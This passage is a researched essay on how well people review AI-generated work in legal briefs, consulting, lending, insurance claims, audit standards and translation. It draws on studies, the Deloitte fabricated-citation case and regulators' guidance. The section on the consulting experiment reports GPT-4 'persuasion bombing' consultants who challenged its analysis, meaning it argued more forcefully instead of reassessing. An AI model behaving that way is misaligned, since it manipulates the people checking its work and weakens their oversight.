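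*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal site Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no measurements of lawyers' time. It argues that lawyers have always had to verify junior colleagues' work, and that editing a reasonable draft is faster than starting from scratch. It adds that even before AI, many litigators cited cases they had never read, relying on summaries and on citations copied from old briefs. Liu and colleagues offer some support for this last claim, since their AI checker found citation errors in briefs that predate language models.

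A lawyer with more than thirty years in practice replied in the comments that established research methods at least led people to real cases, whereas someone can waste a long time searching for one that doesn't exist. The critique also blames lawyers for using general chatbots instead of legal research tools. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found error rates of 17–33% in AI tools built for legal research. Current products may be better.

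Suppose, using invented numbers, that a brief cites 20 cases and each takes 20 minutes to read properly. Finding the cases and writing the brief would take 3 hours 20 minutes by hand or one hour with AI.

| Method | Finding cases and writing | Reading or checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, reading every case | 3 h 20 min | 6 h 40 min | 10 h |
| With AI, reading every case | 1 h | 6 h 40 min | 7 h 40 min |
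| With AI, confirming only that each case exists | 1 h | 40 min | 1 h 40 min |

A careful lawyer saves 2 hours 20 minutes on this brief, so Yuvaraj's conclusion is too strong in this case. But a lawyer who only looks up the cases saves 8 hours 20 minutes, mostly by not reading them. A firm that plans around the larger saving leaves no time to check the holdings. Software does that part of the check least well, and an opponent may find it the hardest part to fault.

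The careful lawyer's time saving also disappears if the AI draft cites 27 cases instead of 20, because reading them then takes nine hours. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models cite more cases per document, and that these are generally less well known than the landmark cases early models tended to cite, which makes them harder to verify.

Better tools can make checking faster. In the experiment on creditors' court papers described earlier, AI help made people both faster and more accurate. If similar help cut reading time by 30%, the 20-case brief would take 5 hours 40 minutes. Yuvaraj's argument assumes lawyers must verify manually, so it weakens as tools do more of the searching for the relevant passage.

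Lawyers could also save time by checking less where a tool has proved reliable. The American Bar Association's ethics Opinion 512 allows this if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. *From Process to Evidence* points out that many lawyers can't run such a test, and that a model's performance can change even when its name stays the same. Without current test results, lawyers have to verify everything or accept a risk they can't measure. Where a court requires careful review, a lawyer can certify that it took place even though no one knows what share of the errors it caught.

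## Consultants, lenders and insurers reviewing AI output

Consulting clients pay for analysis they can't easily do themselves, which makes errors harder for them to notice, and consultants rarely face an opponent who looks up every citation. In lending and insurance, software often decides which cases a person reviews at all. Consulting has a large experiment on professionals using AI, but most of what is known about everyday review in these industries comes from public failures, surveys and leaked records.

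### A task chosen to defeat the AI

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On a set of 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers than those without it.

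The researchers also chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes and advise a chief executive on which brand to back. Senior BCG staff had designed the task to resemble normal work, so consultants had no sign from it that the AI would fail. The researchers call the boundary of AI's abilities a "jagged frontier" because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

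According to a summary of *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 84.5% of consultants without AI got this task right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI. The average gap is 19 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers more than doubled. Because consultants were randomly assigned to the groups, at least 19 in every 100 with AI got the task wrong when they would have got it right alone.

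They also finished sooner, as Lijo points out. He suggests judging this trade-off by dividing the average time saved per task by the increase in the share of tasks with an error. If AI saves 18 minutes per task and adds three errors per hundred tasks, it is worthwhile only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. With 19 additional errors per hundred and the same saving, the limit falls to 95 minutes. Dealing with the effects of bad advice to a chief executive could easily take longer than that.

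The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have checked lightly because no real client would suffer. Lijo notes that the published data can't separate these explanations. An experiment could do so by varying the stakes or telling participants how often the AI fails on the task.

The 19-point gap was measured with GPT-4, which is long out of date, and current models might solve this task easily. Consultants may still find it hard to recognise where AI will fail. The consultants in the study were also using AI to solve a problem rather than reviewing a finished draft.

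### Handing over the task, or arguing with the model

Researchers later examined how 244 of the consultants had used GPT-4 on the brand problem. According to *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, they analysed nearly 5,000 interactions, or about 20 per person, and sorted people into three groups:

| Group | Share | How they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Went back and forth with the AI throughout |
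| Centaurs | 14% | Kept control of the analysis and used the AI for chosen parts |
| Self-automators | 27% | Handed over the whole task and changed little |

The self-automators, about 66 highly trained consultants, were the fastest. MIT Sloan quotes one of the researchers describing people who copy information into an AI tool, modify the result slightly and paste it into their work, a practice close to rubber-stamping.

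Centaurs gave the most accurate recommendations. In Fortune (2026), the researchers attribute this to centaurs using their own judgment to evaluate what the AI told them. But there were only about 34 centaurs, and nobody assigned them to work that way, so they may already have been better at this kind of problem.

Many people check an AI answer by asking the AI about it, which is much quicker than redoing the analysis. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes an experiment in which this was a poor check. When consultants challenged GPT-4's analysis, its replies defended the analysis more forcefully instead of reassessing it, with appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model sometimes produced large amounts of data and analysis that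 nobody had requested. A consultant who asked one sceptical question could therefore end up with more to check.

Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that pharmaceutical executives had assumed that having people in the workflow took care of the risk. He warned that a reviewer may be persuaded, or "simply beaten down enough", to accept the output.

All of these consultants used the same model, so the study can't show how many wrong answers resulted from the model's persistence. Newer models may be less persistent. Even so, a conversation with the AI is not independent evidence, although a log of it would make the reviewer look engaged. A manager who doubts the import duty in the retailer's memo should check the official tariff instead of asking the chatbot to confirm the figure.

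### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Official documents record much of one real failure. In December 2024, Australia's employment department agreed to pay Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and IT system that automate penalties for welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations.

Deloitte used generative AI at two stages. With the department's consent, it used a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. After finishing the review but before issuing the report, its staff used ChatGPT and an in-house tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations". Deloitte described both uses in a letter of 2 September 2025 that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. An AI model asked to complete a citation can invent the missing parts, and any earlier check of the sources would not have covered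 these changes.

Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that on Tuesday 1 July an official proposed sending comments by Wednesday evening, leaving Deloitte Thursday to deal with edits and formatting before it delivered the report on Friday. The official also listed 11 footnotes with broken links under the heading of formatting, which shows that the client had looked at the footnotes before delivery. But the invented books and articles that later caused the scandal had no links, so checking links would have missed them.

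Seven weeks after delivery, a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* asked about sources that an academic could not verify. The report cited one non-existent book six times, with different page numbers. A few days later, the journalist asked about a quotation from a judge's order in a well-known welfare case. The report attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the order, which do not exist, and misspelled the judge's name.

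Deloitte's first letter said that the errors affected only the footnotes and reference list, but the invented quotation showed that they went further. Deloitte replaced all six citations of the non-existent book with the same chapter from a real one, without page numbers. It replaced an invented article on welfare law with a real article about the structure of the information commissioner's office, plus a second source on regulation. If the claims had come from identifiable sources, Deloitte should have been able to name them, so the substitutions suggest that it had lost track of where some claims came from or had never had a source for them.

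The department then checked the citations line by line. It recorded about 20 entries in the final report that its staff could not find or believed did not exist, some of them repeats. The check was uneven, even though the staff knew the document contained errors and were looking for them. Five footnotes cited a 2017 Ombudsman report under the wrong number, and the department questioned three of them but marked the other two as accurate. Several people may have shared the work, or someone may have thought three corrections were enough.

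Two web addresses in the footnotes ended in fragments such as "dewr.gov.au+2", which resemble the source labels ChatGPT displays beside its answers. The department marked one of these citations as accurate too.

### What is known about Deloitte's review

Deloitte told the finance department that the whole team had been trained on AI, including the importance of checking output against source materials. It said staff had reviewed the AI output, and that "while this review corrected some errors, not all were identified". Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) said in a letter of apology from its chief executive that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion".

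Both statements can be true, since staff may have done some checking but less than the firm's rules required. The letters don't show who reviewed the citations, how long they spent, whether they opened any sources or what the partner read before approving the report. Haste is plausible given the tight timetable, but Deloitte did not say when staff used AI for the citations, and the letters don't attribute the errors to the deadline. Trust in the tool, or an assumption that someone else had checked, would explain the errors just as well.

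The client also lacked information that might have changed how it checked the work. In a letter released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), a deputy secretary wrote that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling the department that AI had caused them. Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on disclosing AI use to clients.

The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587. Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) reports that Deloitte repaid the money, which was 22% of its fee. By December, the partner responsible was leaving the firm, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), and the department's secretary believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers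 Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that officials were reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers.

The missing checks are hard to defend as a sensible saving. Looking up 141 footnotes at five minutes each would take about 12 hours and cost roughly A$3,500 at an assumed A$300 an hour. If Deloitte had expected even a 4% chance of having to pay the refund, that alone would have justified the cost. The person formatting the footnotes may have seen less reason to check them, because the firm would pay any refund.

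The errors damaged the report's credibility, but the documents don't show that they led to bad advice for the government. A second review, directed by Deloitte's chief risk officer, corrected the citations and the case summary but left every finding and recommendation unchanged. Deloitte called this review independent, although the firm was checking its own work.

Other firms have had similar failures. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a Deloitte health report for a Canadian province that attached real researchers' names to studies that did not exist. According to Constantin, footnotes in PwC's Middle East reports included a web address ending in "chatgpt.com". Someone may have copied a genuine link from the chatbot, but the ending should have prompted a reviewer to check the source. In November 2026, *Accenture accused of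 publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reported allegations of up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies in one Accenture paper.

These errors can go unnoticed for months. KPMG published its error-filled paper on AI in 2025, and an investigation exposed it the following June (Moon, 2026, *A report on the benefits of AI*). Nobody knows how many sound reports these firms published in the same period, so we can't tell from these cases what share of their AI-assisted work contains errors or whether that share is rising.

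### More output for the same reviewers

Tate and Yang's industry panel, described earlier, suggests one reason such checks might fail. In Open Forum, they report that managers now expect work that used to take days or weeks to be done within hours. Staff also use AI to produce proposals and reports in fields they don't know well, and experts have to correct the results.

If the creator's share of the work fell from 80% to 20%, as they estimate, total review work can grow even when each report takes no longer to review. Suppose a report once took its writer 32 hours and its reviewer eight. If review still takes eight hours, a 20% share means the writer now needs only two. A writer who keeps working 32 hours can then produce 16 reports, which need 128 hours of review instead of eight. A firm that also cuts staff, as one manager on the panel planned to do, can only keep up by reviewing each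 report less or producing fewer of them.

Survey evidence suggests that some workers use AI output they doubt. *How AI turned your best work into the bare minimum* (Schawbel, 2026) describes a survey of 2,500 employees and IT decision-makers in ten countries. It found that 43% of employees had used AI-generated content they suspected was poor or contained errors, and 77% said AI work took longer to review than human work. Sixty percent felt pressure to use AI to be more productive.

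Automation bias alone does not easily explain the first figure, because these people had noticed a possible problem and used the content anyway. Lack of time would explain it, but so would low stakes. Someone who did this once also counts the same as someone who does it every day. Schawbel runs the research firm that conducted the survey with GoTo, a software company. The survey covered many kinds of work, not just consulting.

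The claim that Wharton researchers found the "AI writes, humans review" model to be failing has weaker support. *Wharton Study Finds 'AI Writes, Humans Review' Model Failing* (gentic.news, 2026), an AI-generated article, repeats the claim but names no paper or authors and gives no figures. The Wharton research on incentives described earlier is a mathematical argument about what it costs to motivate reviewers, and doesn't measure how well they review.

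For consulting as a whole, the evidence on review time is self-reported. No large firm appears to have published logs of how long its managers spend on AI drafts, which sources they open or what share of errors they catch.

### How a review queue works in finance

A consultant's reviewer normally receives every report. In finance, a model often sorts cases first and sends people only some of them.

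In lending, a model typically scores each application. The lender may automatically approve applications with high scores, refuse those with low scores, and send the rest to an underwriter, who can ask for more documents before deciding. An insurer may pay simple claims automatically and refer unusual or expensive ones to a claims handler. In fraud detection, software flags suspicious payments, and an analyst closes each alert or investigates further. Many of these systems are older than generative AI and produce a score or a flag instead of a written draft. If AI also wrote a summary of each case, the reviewer would have to check that too.

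Reviewers can't correct errors in cases they never see, such as a fraudulent payment that the model approves without raising an alert. Lowering the alert threshold sends more fraud to reviewers but leaves them less time for each case.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's customers make 100,000 payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent. Four analysts have 32 hours between them to review alerts, and they catch 90% of the fraud in their queue when they spend 1.9 minutes per alert. The table uses the same detection formula as the earlier calculations.

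| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Fraudulent payments in the queue | 80 | 90 |
| Minutes per alert | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 54% |
| Fraudulent payments caught | 72 | 48 |

The more sensitive system finds more fraud, but the bank stops less of it. The calculation assumes that analysts divide their time equally among alerts, so they could do better by starting with the riskiest ones. It also ignores people's tendency to miss rare targets, which could make the results in the second column worse because only 3% of its alerts are genuine, instead of 8%.

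Reviewers also learn about some mistakes much sooner than others. An underwriter who overrules the model and approves a loan may have to explain the decision if the borrower defaults. If the underwriter accepts the model's refusal of an applicant who would have repaid, the applicant goes elsewhere and the lender never learns of the mistake. If the accountability view is right, underwriters should therefore examine approvals more closely than refusals. Fraud analysts have a similar reason to look closely before dismissing an alert, because the customer will probably complain if the money disappears.

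### Cigna's one-second reviews

The best-known figures on the speed of insurance review come from Cigna, a large US health insurer, and don't involve generative AI. In the ProPublica article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described PxDx, a system that compared the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the codes didn't match, a company doctor signed off on the denial, often as part of a batch.

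Internal records showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At two minutes per claim, barely enough time to open a patient's file, the reviews would have taken 10,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple tool that matched codes, did not use AI, and helped the company pay doctors faster for routine procedures. The reviews could leave patients with the bill, but Cigna said they did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment.

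The average doesn't show how long a doctor looked at any particular claim, because one click could cover many. But at that average, doctors could not have read the files of more than a small fraction of patients. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so a patient could reasonably think a doctor had considered their case.

This is weak evidence that review decays, since Cigna had designed the process for speed and the figures don't show doctors becoming less careful over time. A doctor would add little to a comparison of codes if mismatches almost always meant that Cigna didn't owe the money, but a mismatch can also come from a clerical mistake or an unusual case that the list doesn't cover. A wrong denial mainly costs the patient, while the insurer keeps the money unless someone appeals. Appeals would be a poor measure of accuracy,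 because many people pay a small bill without disputing it.

The Cigna figures became public only because reporters obtained internal records. Lenders and insurers do not appear to publish comparable records, so outsiders cannot tell whether spending a second per case is unusual, or whether reviewers who take longer catch more mistakes.

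## Audit standards for AI-assisted evidence

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they contain a *material misstatement*, an error or omission large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. Insurers and lenders can keep their reviewers' work private, but an audit team has to keep a file of its checks, which a regulator's inspectors may later read. If written rules can make the review of AI output visible to outsiders in any field, they should do so in auditing.

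### What an audit file records

Audit evidence is the information on which an auditor bases an opinion about a company's accounts. Suppose a furniture retailer's accounts show £4 million of rent. A junior auditor might choose 30 payments, compare each with the lease and the bank statement, and write up the results in a working paper. A manager reviews the paper, asks about anything that looks wrong and signs it off, usually with a click that records a name and date.

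Under ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, the file has to show who did the work, who reviewed it, and the date and extent of the review. It should also let an experienced auditor from outside the team understand what the team did and how it reached its conclusions. But under the standard's guidance, the team doesn't need evidence of review on every working paper. The same requirements apply to manual and automated work, according to ICAS's *IAASB’s Technology Working Group publishes non-authoritative support material*, although automation may change what is worth recording.

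UK auditors now use AI to summarise minutes, check financial statements, translate documents, categorise contracts and match supporting documents to samples, according to Board Agenda's *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (2026). In the rent test, a tool could find the lease and bank entry for each of the 30 payments and give the auditor a list of matches to review. But it might match a payment to the wrong shop's lease because the amounts agree. Given Ahuja's results on financial documents, an auditor can't assume that a tool that reads leases well will also match payments well.

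A tool could also compare every rent payment with its lease, instead of checking just 30 payments. That would cover more of the accounts, but the result for each payment may be less conclusive than a careful manual test.

### The UK regulator's guidance

In March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, issued guidance on generative and agentic AI. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) calls it a world first for an audit regulator. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the guidance explains how existing standards apply to AI tools and creates no new ones. The FRC wrote it for the central teams that develop these tools at audit firms, not for the auditors who review the output.

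The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) identifies three risks to audit quality:

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| The output is deficient | A tool assesses a company's controls one by one and overlooks a weakness they share |
| The auditor misuses a sound output | A tool summarises the leases in a set of contracts, and the auditor takes this for a summary of the contracts as a whole |
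| The firm's method breaches auditing standards | The firm treats a tool's output as stronger evidence than it is |

Only the first is an error by the AI. In the lease example, a reviewer could check the summary against the contracts and find every statement correct. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have to notice that nobody searched the contracts for other obligations.

The FRC mentions that human expertise may erode over time, but classes this as a risk to the organisation and leaves it out of the guidance. This risk is hard to separate from audit quality, because if Bainbridge was right that people who monitor automated systems lose the skills they need to take over, an audit firm that loses expertise will eventually produce worse audits.

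Firms can reduce the risk of deficient AI output in four ways. They can design the tool well, for example by splitting a long task into steps or having a second model review the first one's work. They can certify it by testing it on ordinary and unusual cases before auditors rely on it. They can train staff and restrict how they use the tool, such as by having them choose prompts from a tested library. They can also have people review the output.

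For that last step, the FRC wants reviewers who are competent to spot the likely errors, which may require a specialist. Reviewers should check that the output is complete, accurate and consistent with what they know about the company. They may also need to form their own view and compare it with the output. For example, someone reviewing an AI-written list of the risks in a company's accounts might identify the risks themselves.

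The FRC's guidance is much more specific than an instruction to keep a human in the loop, but it doesn't discuss how many outputs one person can review or what should happen when a deadline leaves too little time. A competent reviewer with 20 AI summaries to clear by the evening would meet the FRC's description but wouldn't have time to review them properly.

### Control points for agents

An error an AI agent makes early in a task can affect everything that follows. The agent may also lose track of its task, because compressing its earlier work to fit its limited working memory can gradually change the meaning of the original instruction.

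The FRC therefore recommends *control points*, where the agent waits for a person to review its intermediate work, authorise an action or choose the next step. A firm might put one after a particular output, before a particular action, or after a set amount of time. An agent auditing the retailer's rent might have to stop after extracting the lease terms, so that an auditor could check them before it calculated the expected rent.

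Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that adding control points doesn't necessarily increase scrutiny. The FRC lists automation bias among the reasons an auditor may make a bad decision at a control point. It advises firms to place control points where errors are likely to occur and cause harm, which should at least avoid a long run of trivial approvals.

A firm can also let the agent decide when to stop for human review. In one of the FRC's two worked examples, a tool that reads contracts refers a classification to a person when its confidence is low. This depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty. The models in Ahuja's tests did this poorly on summaries of real filings, and a model like them would often carry on when it should have stopped.

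### Lighter review after good test results

The FRC accepts that a firm may reasonably review a tool's output less extensively if the tool consistently does well in testing and staff know how to use it. The firm may need more review if auditors write their own prompts, because central testing is then less informative about how the tool will perform.

The FRC also lets a firm tolerate more AI errors if the whole procedure still reduces the risk of a wrong audit opinion more effectively. For example, the contract tool reads all of a company's sales contracts, scores each one for signs that the company may have recorded revenue wrongly, and selects those with high scores. Auditors then test the selected contracts in detail. They have to check whether the overall result fits what they know about the company, but not how the tool classified each contract.

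Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 contracts misstate revenue, and the auditors can test 50. A random sample would include one of the 20 on average. If an AI tool selects the 50 and includes 12 of the 20, the auditors have a chance to find 12 errors, so even a tool that misses the other eight can improve the audit.

The real gain would be smaller, because auditors often already choose contracts by risk. Auditors can also use a random sample, but not the tool's selection, to estimate the error rate across all the contracts. The eight that the tool overlooked may have something in common, such as a side agreement in an unusual format.

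The FRC asks auditors testing the selected contracts to watch for signs that the others are riskier than expected. But if the tool never selects contracts with side agreements, the auditors will never see one. They could also test some of the unselected contracts, but a random 25 of the other 950 would have only about a 19% chance of including any of the eight with side agreements.

The FRC lets firms use their professional judgment to decide how good the test results must be. Lijo calculates that a firm might need hundreds of error-free audits before it stops checking, which suggests that a few successful trials are not enough. Firms may retest a tool after an update, a change of use, signs of trouble or the passage of time, but the FRC doesn't set a specific trigger for retesting. The military inspection rules described earlier were stricter, since a single bad lot forced inspectors to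 return to normal sampling.

While a firm tries out a new tool, its audit teams often still carry out the usual procedure in full. If the firm kept both sets of results, it would learn which errors the tool makes and which of those errors reviewers miss.

### Reading the board minutes

The FRC's other worked example is a tool for reviewing a company's board minutes, which auditors read for signs of risk such as a lawsuit or a failing division. The tool divides the minutes into numbered passages, summarises each meeting, looks for themes over the year, and combines the results into one summary that cites the passages it used. It is prompted to include anything that might be relevant.

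The auditor must still read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate, however good it seems. The auditor must look more closely at the cited passages wherever the summary conflicts with what they already knew or affects their assessment of risk. The hypothetical firm in the example considers a more complex tool that might make this reading unnecessary, but doubts that current models would be reliable enough.

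This rule is sensible because only someone who reads the minutes can find out what the summary left out. It also means the tool saves little reading time. Its main benefits are directing the auditor's attention and perhaps picking up a theme the auditor would have missed. An auditor in a hurry can save much more time by relying on the summary alone.

Skipping the minutes does more harm than it may seem to, because the firm sets the tool's required accuracy on the assumption that auditors will read them. The FRC notes that the firm would have accepted fewer errors in testing if auditors didn't have to read the minutes. Suppose the tool omits something important from 5% of summaries, and auditors who read the minutes notice 80% of these omissions. The firm certifies the tool because only 1% of summaries will have an omission that nobody notices. If auditors stop reading the minutes, that rises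 to 5%, and the firm is relying on a tool that it would have rejected for unreviewed use.

### Automation bias in the guidance

Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, told ICAEW he was disappointed to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph, on Page 35". He thought the coverage of it was tiny compared with the detail on process and compliance, and he worried about the long-term effect on auditors' professional judgment.

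The count is slightly unfair, since the guidance briefly mentions the bias on four other pages, but Clark is right about the substance. On page 35, the guidance suggests that firms train staff in strategies for avoiding automation bias, but it doesn't describe any. On the other pages, it mostly tells auditors to be aware of the bias. Awareness alone seems unlikely to be enough, because Mosier and colleagues' experiment with pilots showed that even professionals who know they are accountable don't reliably double-check automation.

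Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, said the guidance assumes that firms have specialists in technology and audit methods, but small firms rely on outside suppliers for both. Clark added that many AI tools arrive as new features in products that firms already use, and wanted advice on what to ask the vendors. Small firms may have to depend more on their reviewers than large firms do, because they are less able to test the tools.

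International guidance warns of the bias too, but IFAC's *Technology Frequently Asked Questions* also suggests that technology may reduce other biases, such as overconfidence and groupthink, because it uses only the information people give it. That argument applies better to a program that adds up invoices than to a language model, whose output can reflect errors and biases in its training data.

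### The international drafts

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), on which many countries base their own standards. In August 2026, it published drafts of three revised standards, with comments due by 15 December (IAASB, 2026). It chose broad principles over rules for particular technologies because it expects technology to keep changing quickly.

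ISA 500 covers audit evidence. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's standards board, the AUASB, summarises the proposed changes to it. Information would become audit evidence only after auditors had applied audit procedures to it. They would have to evaluate its relevance and reliability, not just consider them. Depending on the purpose of the test, reliability could involve accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility.

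Under this definition, an AI summary of board minutes wouldn't count as evidence just because someone put it in the file. But auditors can use tools to carry out audit procedures, so the definition doesn't by itself guarantee that a person reads the minutes.

The draft covers such tools in an appendix of guidance and has no technology-specific requirements. An early version, reproduced in the AUASB's (2026) March meeting papers, left the decision to use the tools to auditors' judgment. Under that version, auditors' responsibilities stay the same whether they carry out a procedure manually or with a tool.

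The draft revision of ISA 330 could make mistakes in AI summaries more serious. Auditors must now directly test every material category in the accounts, even where they see little risk of error. The IAASB proposes to drop this requirement and rely more on auditors' assessment of risk. To offset this, it would strengthen the requirements to step back and evaluate the evidence, and to document that evaluation. The AUASB office warned that the change may be problematic because risk assessments can be wrong and controls can fail.

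Suppose the retailer's board minutes record that several shops are losing money, which might mean that their fittings are worth less than the accounts show. The AI summary omits this, and the auditor, who doesn't read the minutes, sees little risk in that part of the accounts. The current rule would still require the auditor to test the figure for fittings, but the draft might not, in which case nothing would make up for the omission. Even the current rule is only a partial safeguard, because an auditor could test the figure against old purchase invoices without checking what the fittings are worth now.

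The third draft, ISA 520, covers tests in which auditors estimate a figure and compare it with the accounts. They would have to decide in advance how large a difference to accept, up to a ceiling tied to what is material. If the retailer has 40 shops with an average rent of £90,000, the auditor would expect total rent of £3.6 million. If the accounts show £4 million and the acceptable difference is £250,000, the auditor would have to investigate the £400,000 gap.

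A test like this leaves an expectation, a limit and a difference in the file, and an inspector can recalculate all three. The AUASB office suggested adding that auditors shouldn't raise the limit after seeing the difference. An auditor on deadline could otherwise raise it to avoid investigating the difference.

In its work plan, the IAASB (2026) aims to finalize these standards in the last quarter of 2027. They would apply to accounting periods that begin about 18 months after approval. For a company whose financial year matches the calendar year, the first accounts affected would be those for 2030, which auditors would finish checking in 2031.

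In the meantime, the IAASB is publishing four guides on managing the quality of AI tools. The first came out in November 2026, according to ISCA's *International News* (2026). The guide on how audit teams should use and oversee the tools should follow in April or May 2027, according to the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*. None of the guides adds requirements. The IAASB (2026) explains in its summary of roundtable discussions that it can produce guidance sooner than new standards and update it as practice changes. But an audit team under pressure can set guidance aside more easily than a standard.

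### American rules and regulators' findings

In the United States, PCAOB amendments on technology-assisted analysis apply to audits of financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. They cover how auditors analyse electronic data, including how they investigate items that a program has flagged. The PCAOB doesn't appear to have issued an auditing standard specifically on generative AI. According to the AUASB papers, its standards still require auditors to test material parts of the accounts even where they consider the risk low, a safeguard that the IAASB proposes to remove.

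The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), with members from 56 jurisdictions, published a report on audit technology in 2026. IFIAR considers a human-led approach essential as firms adopt AI, according to Acts Online's *IFIAR* (2026). It also encourages firms to set up a formal system to manage the risks and ensure staff follow their policies, according to SA Accounting Academy's *IFIAR 2026 Report on the Use of Technology in Audits*. Such a system may help, but invented material still reached the court from Sullivan & Cromwell, which had an AI policy and compulsory training.

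Regulators know little about how well auditors review AI output. Board Agenda reports that in 2025 the FRC examined how six large audit firms monitor their use of automated tools, and found that the firms weren't formally measuring how the tools affected audit quality. Without those measurements, a firm can't tell whether a change in its reviewers' habits has harmed its audits.

Published experiments also don't appear to have tested auditors who review AI work under time pressure. The closest evidence is probably Beck and colleagues' experiment on carbon-emission figures, in which requiring people to correct flagged errors made them accept more wrong figures. Auditors have a similar reason to accept a doubtful match, because rejecting it means finding the right document themselves. But the participants weren't auditors, and they had no professional licence to lose and no manager reviewing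 their work.

### What an inspector could tell from the file

Suppose two auditors receive the same accurate AI summary of a company's board minutes. One spends three hours reading the minutes and finds nothing to add, while the other reads only the summary. In the FRC's example, the auditor records that they used the tool to focus their review, how its output affected any further work, and what they concluded. Both auditors could write identical notes with a name and a date, so their files would not show which of them had read the minutes.

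ISA 230 requires a record of the extent of a review, but an auditor can type "reviewed the minutes in full" without having read them. The IAASB decided not to add documentation requirements to draft ISA 500. AUASB's *Impact of AI on Auditors* recommends detailed records of the tool's design and use, its data, assumptions, logic and outputs, and the basis for the auditor's conclusions. Most of these records describe the tool, so an inspector could learn how it produced a summary of the minutes without learning whether anyone read the minutes themselves.

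The inspector could read the minutes and look for something that both the AI and the auditor missed. An omission would show that the review had failed, but not whether the auditor had skipped the minutes or read them and overlooked the point. If the AI made no mistake, rereading the minutes would not show whether the auditor had read them.

As AI improves, inspectors therefore have less evidence about whether auditors are checking its output. Suppose the tool omits something important from 2% of summaries, and auditors who read the minutes catch 80% of the omissions. An inspector rereads the minutes for 50 audits and spots every omission that remains. If all the auditors had read the minutes, the inspector would have an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong. If half of them had skipped the minutes, the chance would still be 55%, so a clean inspection would be weak evidence that the auditors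 had read them.

The record is much better in the contract example. The file lists the contracts selected, the signs of risk in each and the auditors' tests. An inspector can repeat a test on one of those contracts and compare the results. An auditor who had signed without testing would have to invent details that might not match the contract. But the file gives much less evidence of whether the auditor seriously considered if the tool had chosen the right contracts.

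Audit firms could get a similar record for the minutes if auditors read them and saved their own list of risks before opening the AI summary. The inspector could then compare the list with the summary and see what the auditor had noticed independently. The FRC suggests that reviewers may need to form their own view of a company's risks, but doesn't ask them to keep a record of it. The list would take time to write, and an auditor facing a deadline could ask another AI tool to write it.

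## Editors, translators and peer reviewers

Human review is easier to check in translation than in auditing, where the file rarely shows whether anyone read the document behind an AI summary. Translators have corrected machine drafts for years, often in software that can log every keystroke, and anyone who knows both languages can compare the draft and the correction with the original.

### Light and full post-editing

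*Post-editing* means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. Suppose the retailer needs an English version of its foreign lease. In light post-editing, the translator makes the text accurate and understandable but leaves clumsy wording alone. In full post-editing, the result should read as well as a human translation. In either case, if the machine dropped the "not" from "the tenant may not sublet", the translator has to restore it. Someone who reads only the English will probably miss the error, because "the tenant may sublet" reads naturally.

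A translator who makes few edits may simply be following instructions. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators made about 8 edits per 100 words, and language-technology experts made over 10 more. The paper suggests that the translators were following post-editing guidelines, which usually discourage changes based on taste.

Agencies commonly pay translators by the word, and many pay less per word for post-editing. Terribile, a researcher at the University of Manchester, analysed 90 million words that 879 translators handled for one agency over two and a half years. Post-editing the output of an older generation of machine translation was on average 66% faster than translating from scratch. At that speed, a 40% discount leaves the translator's hourly income unchanged, but a larger one reduces it.

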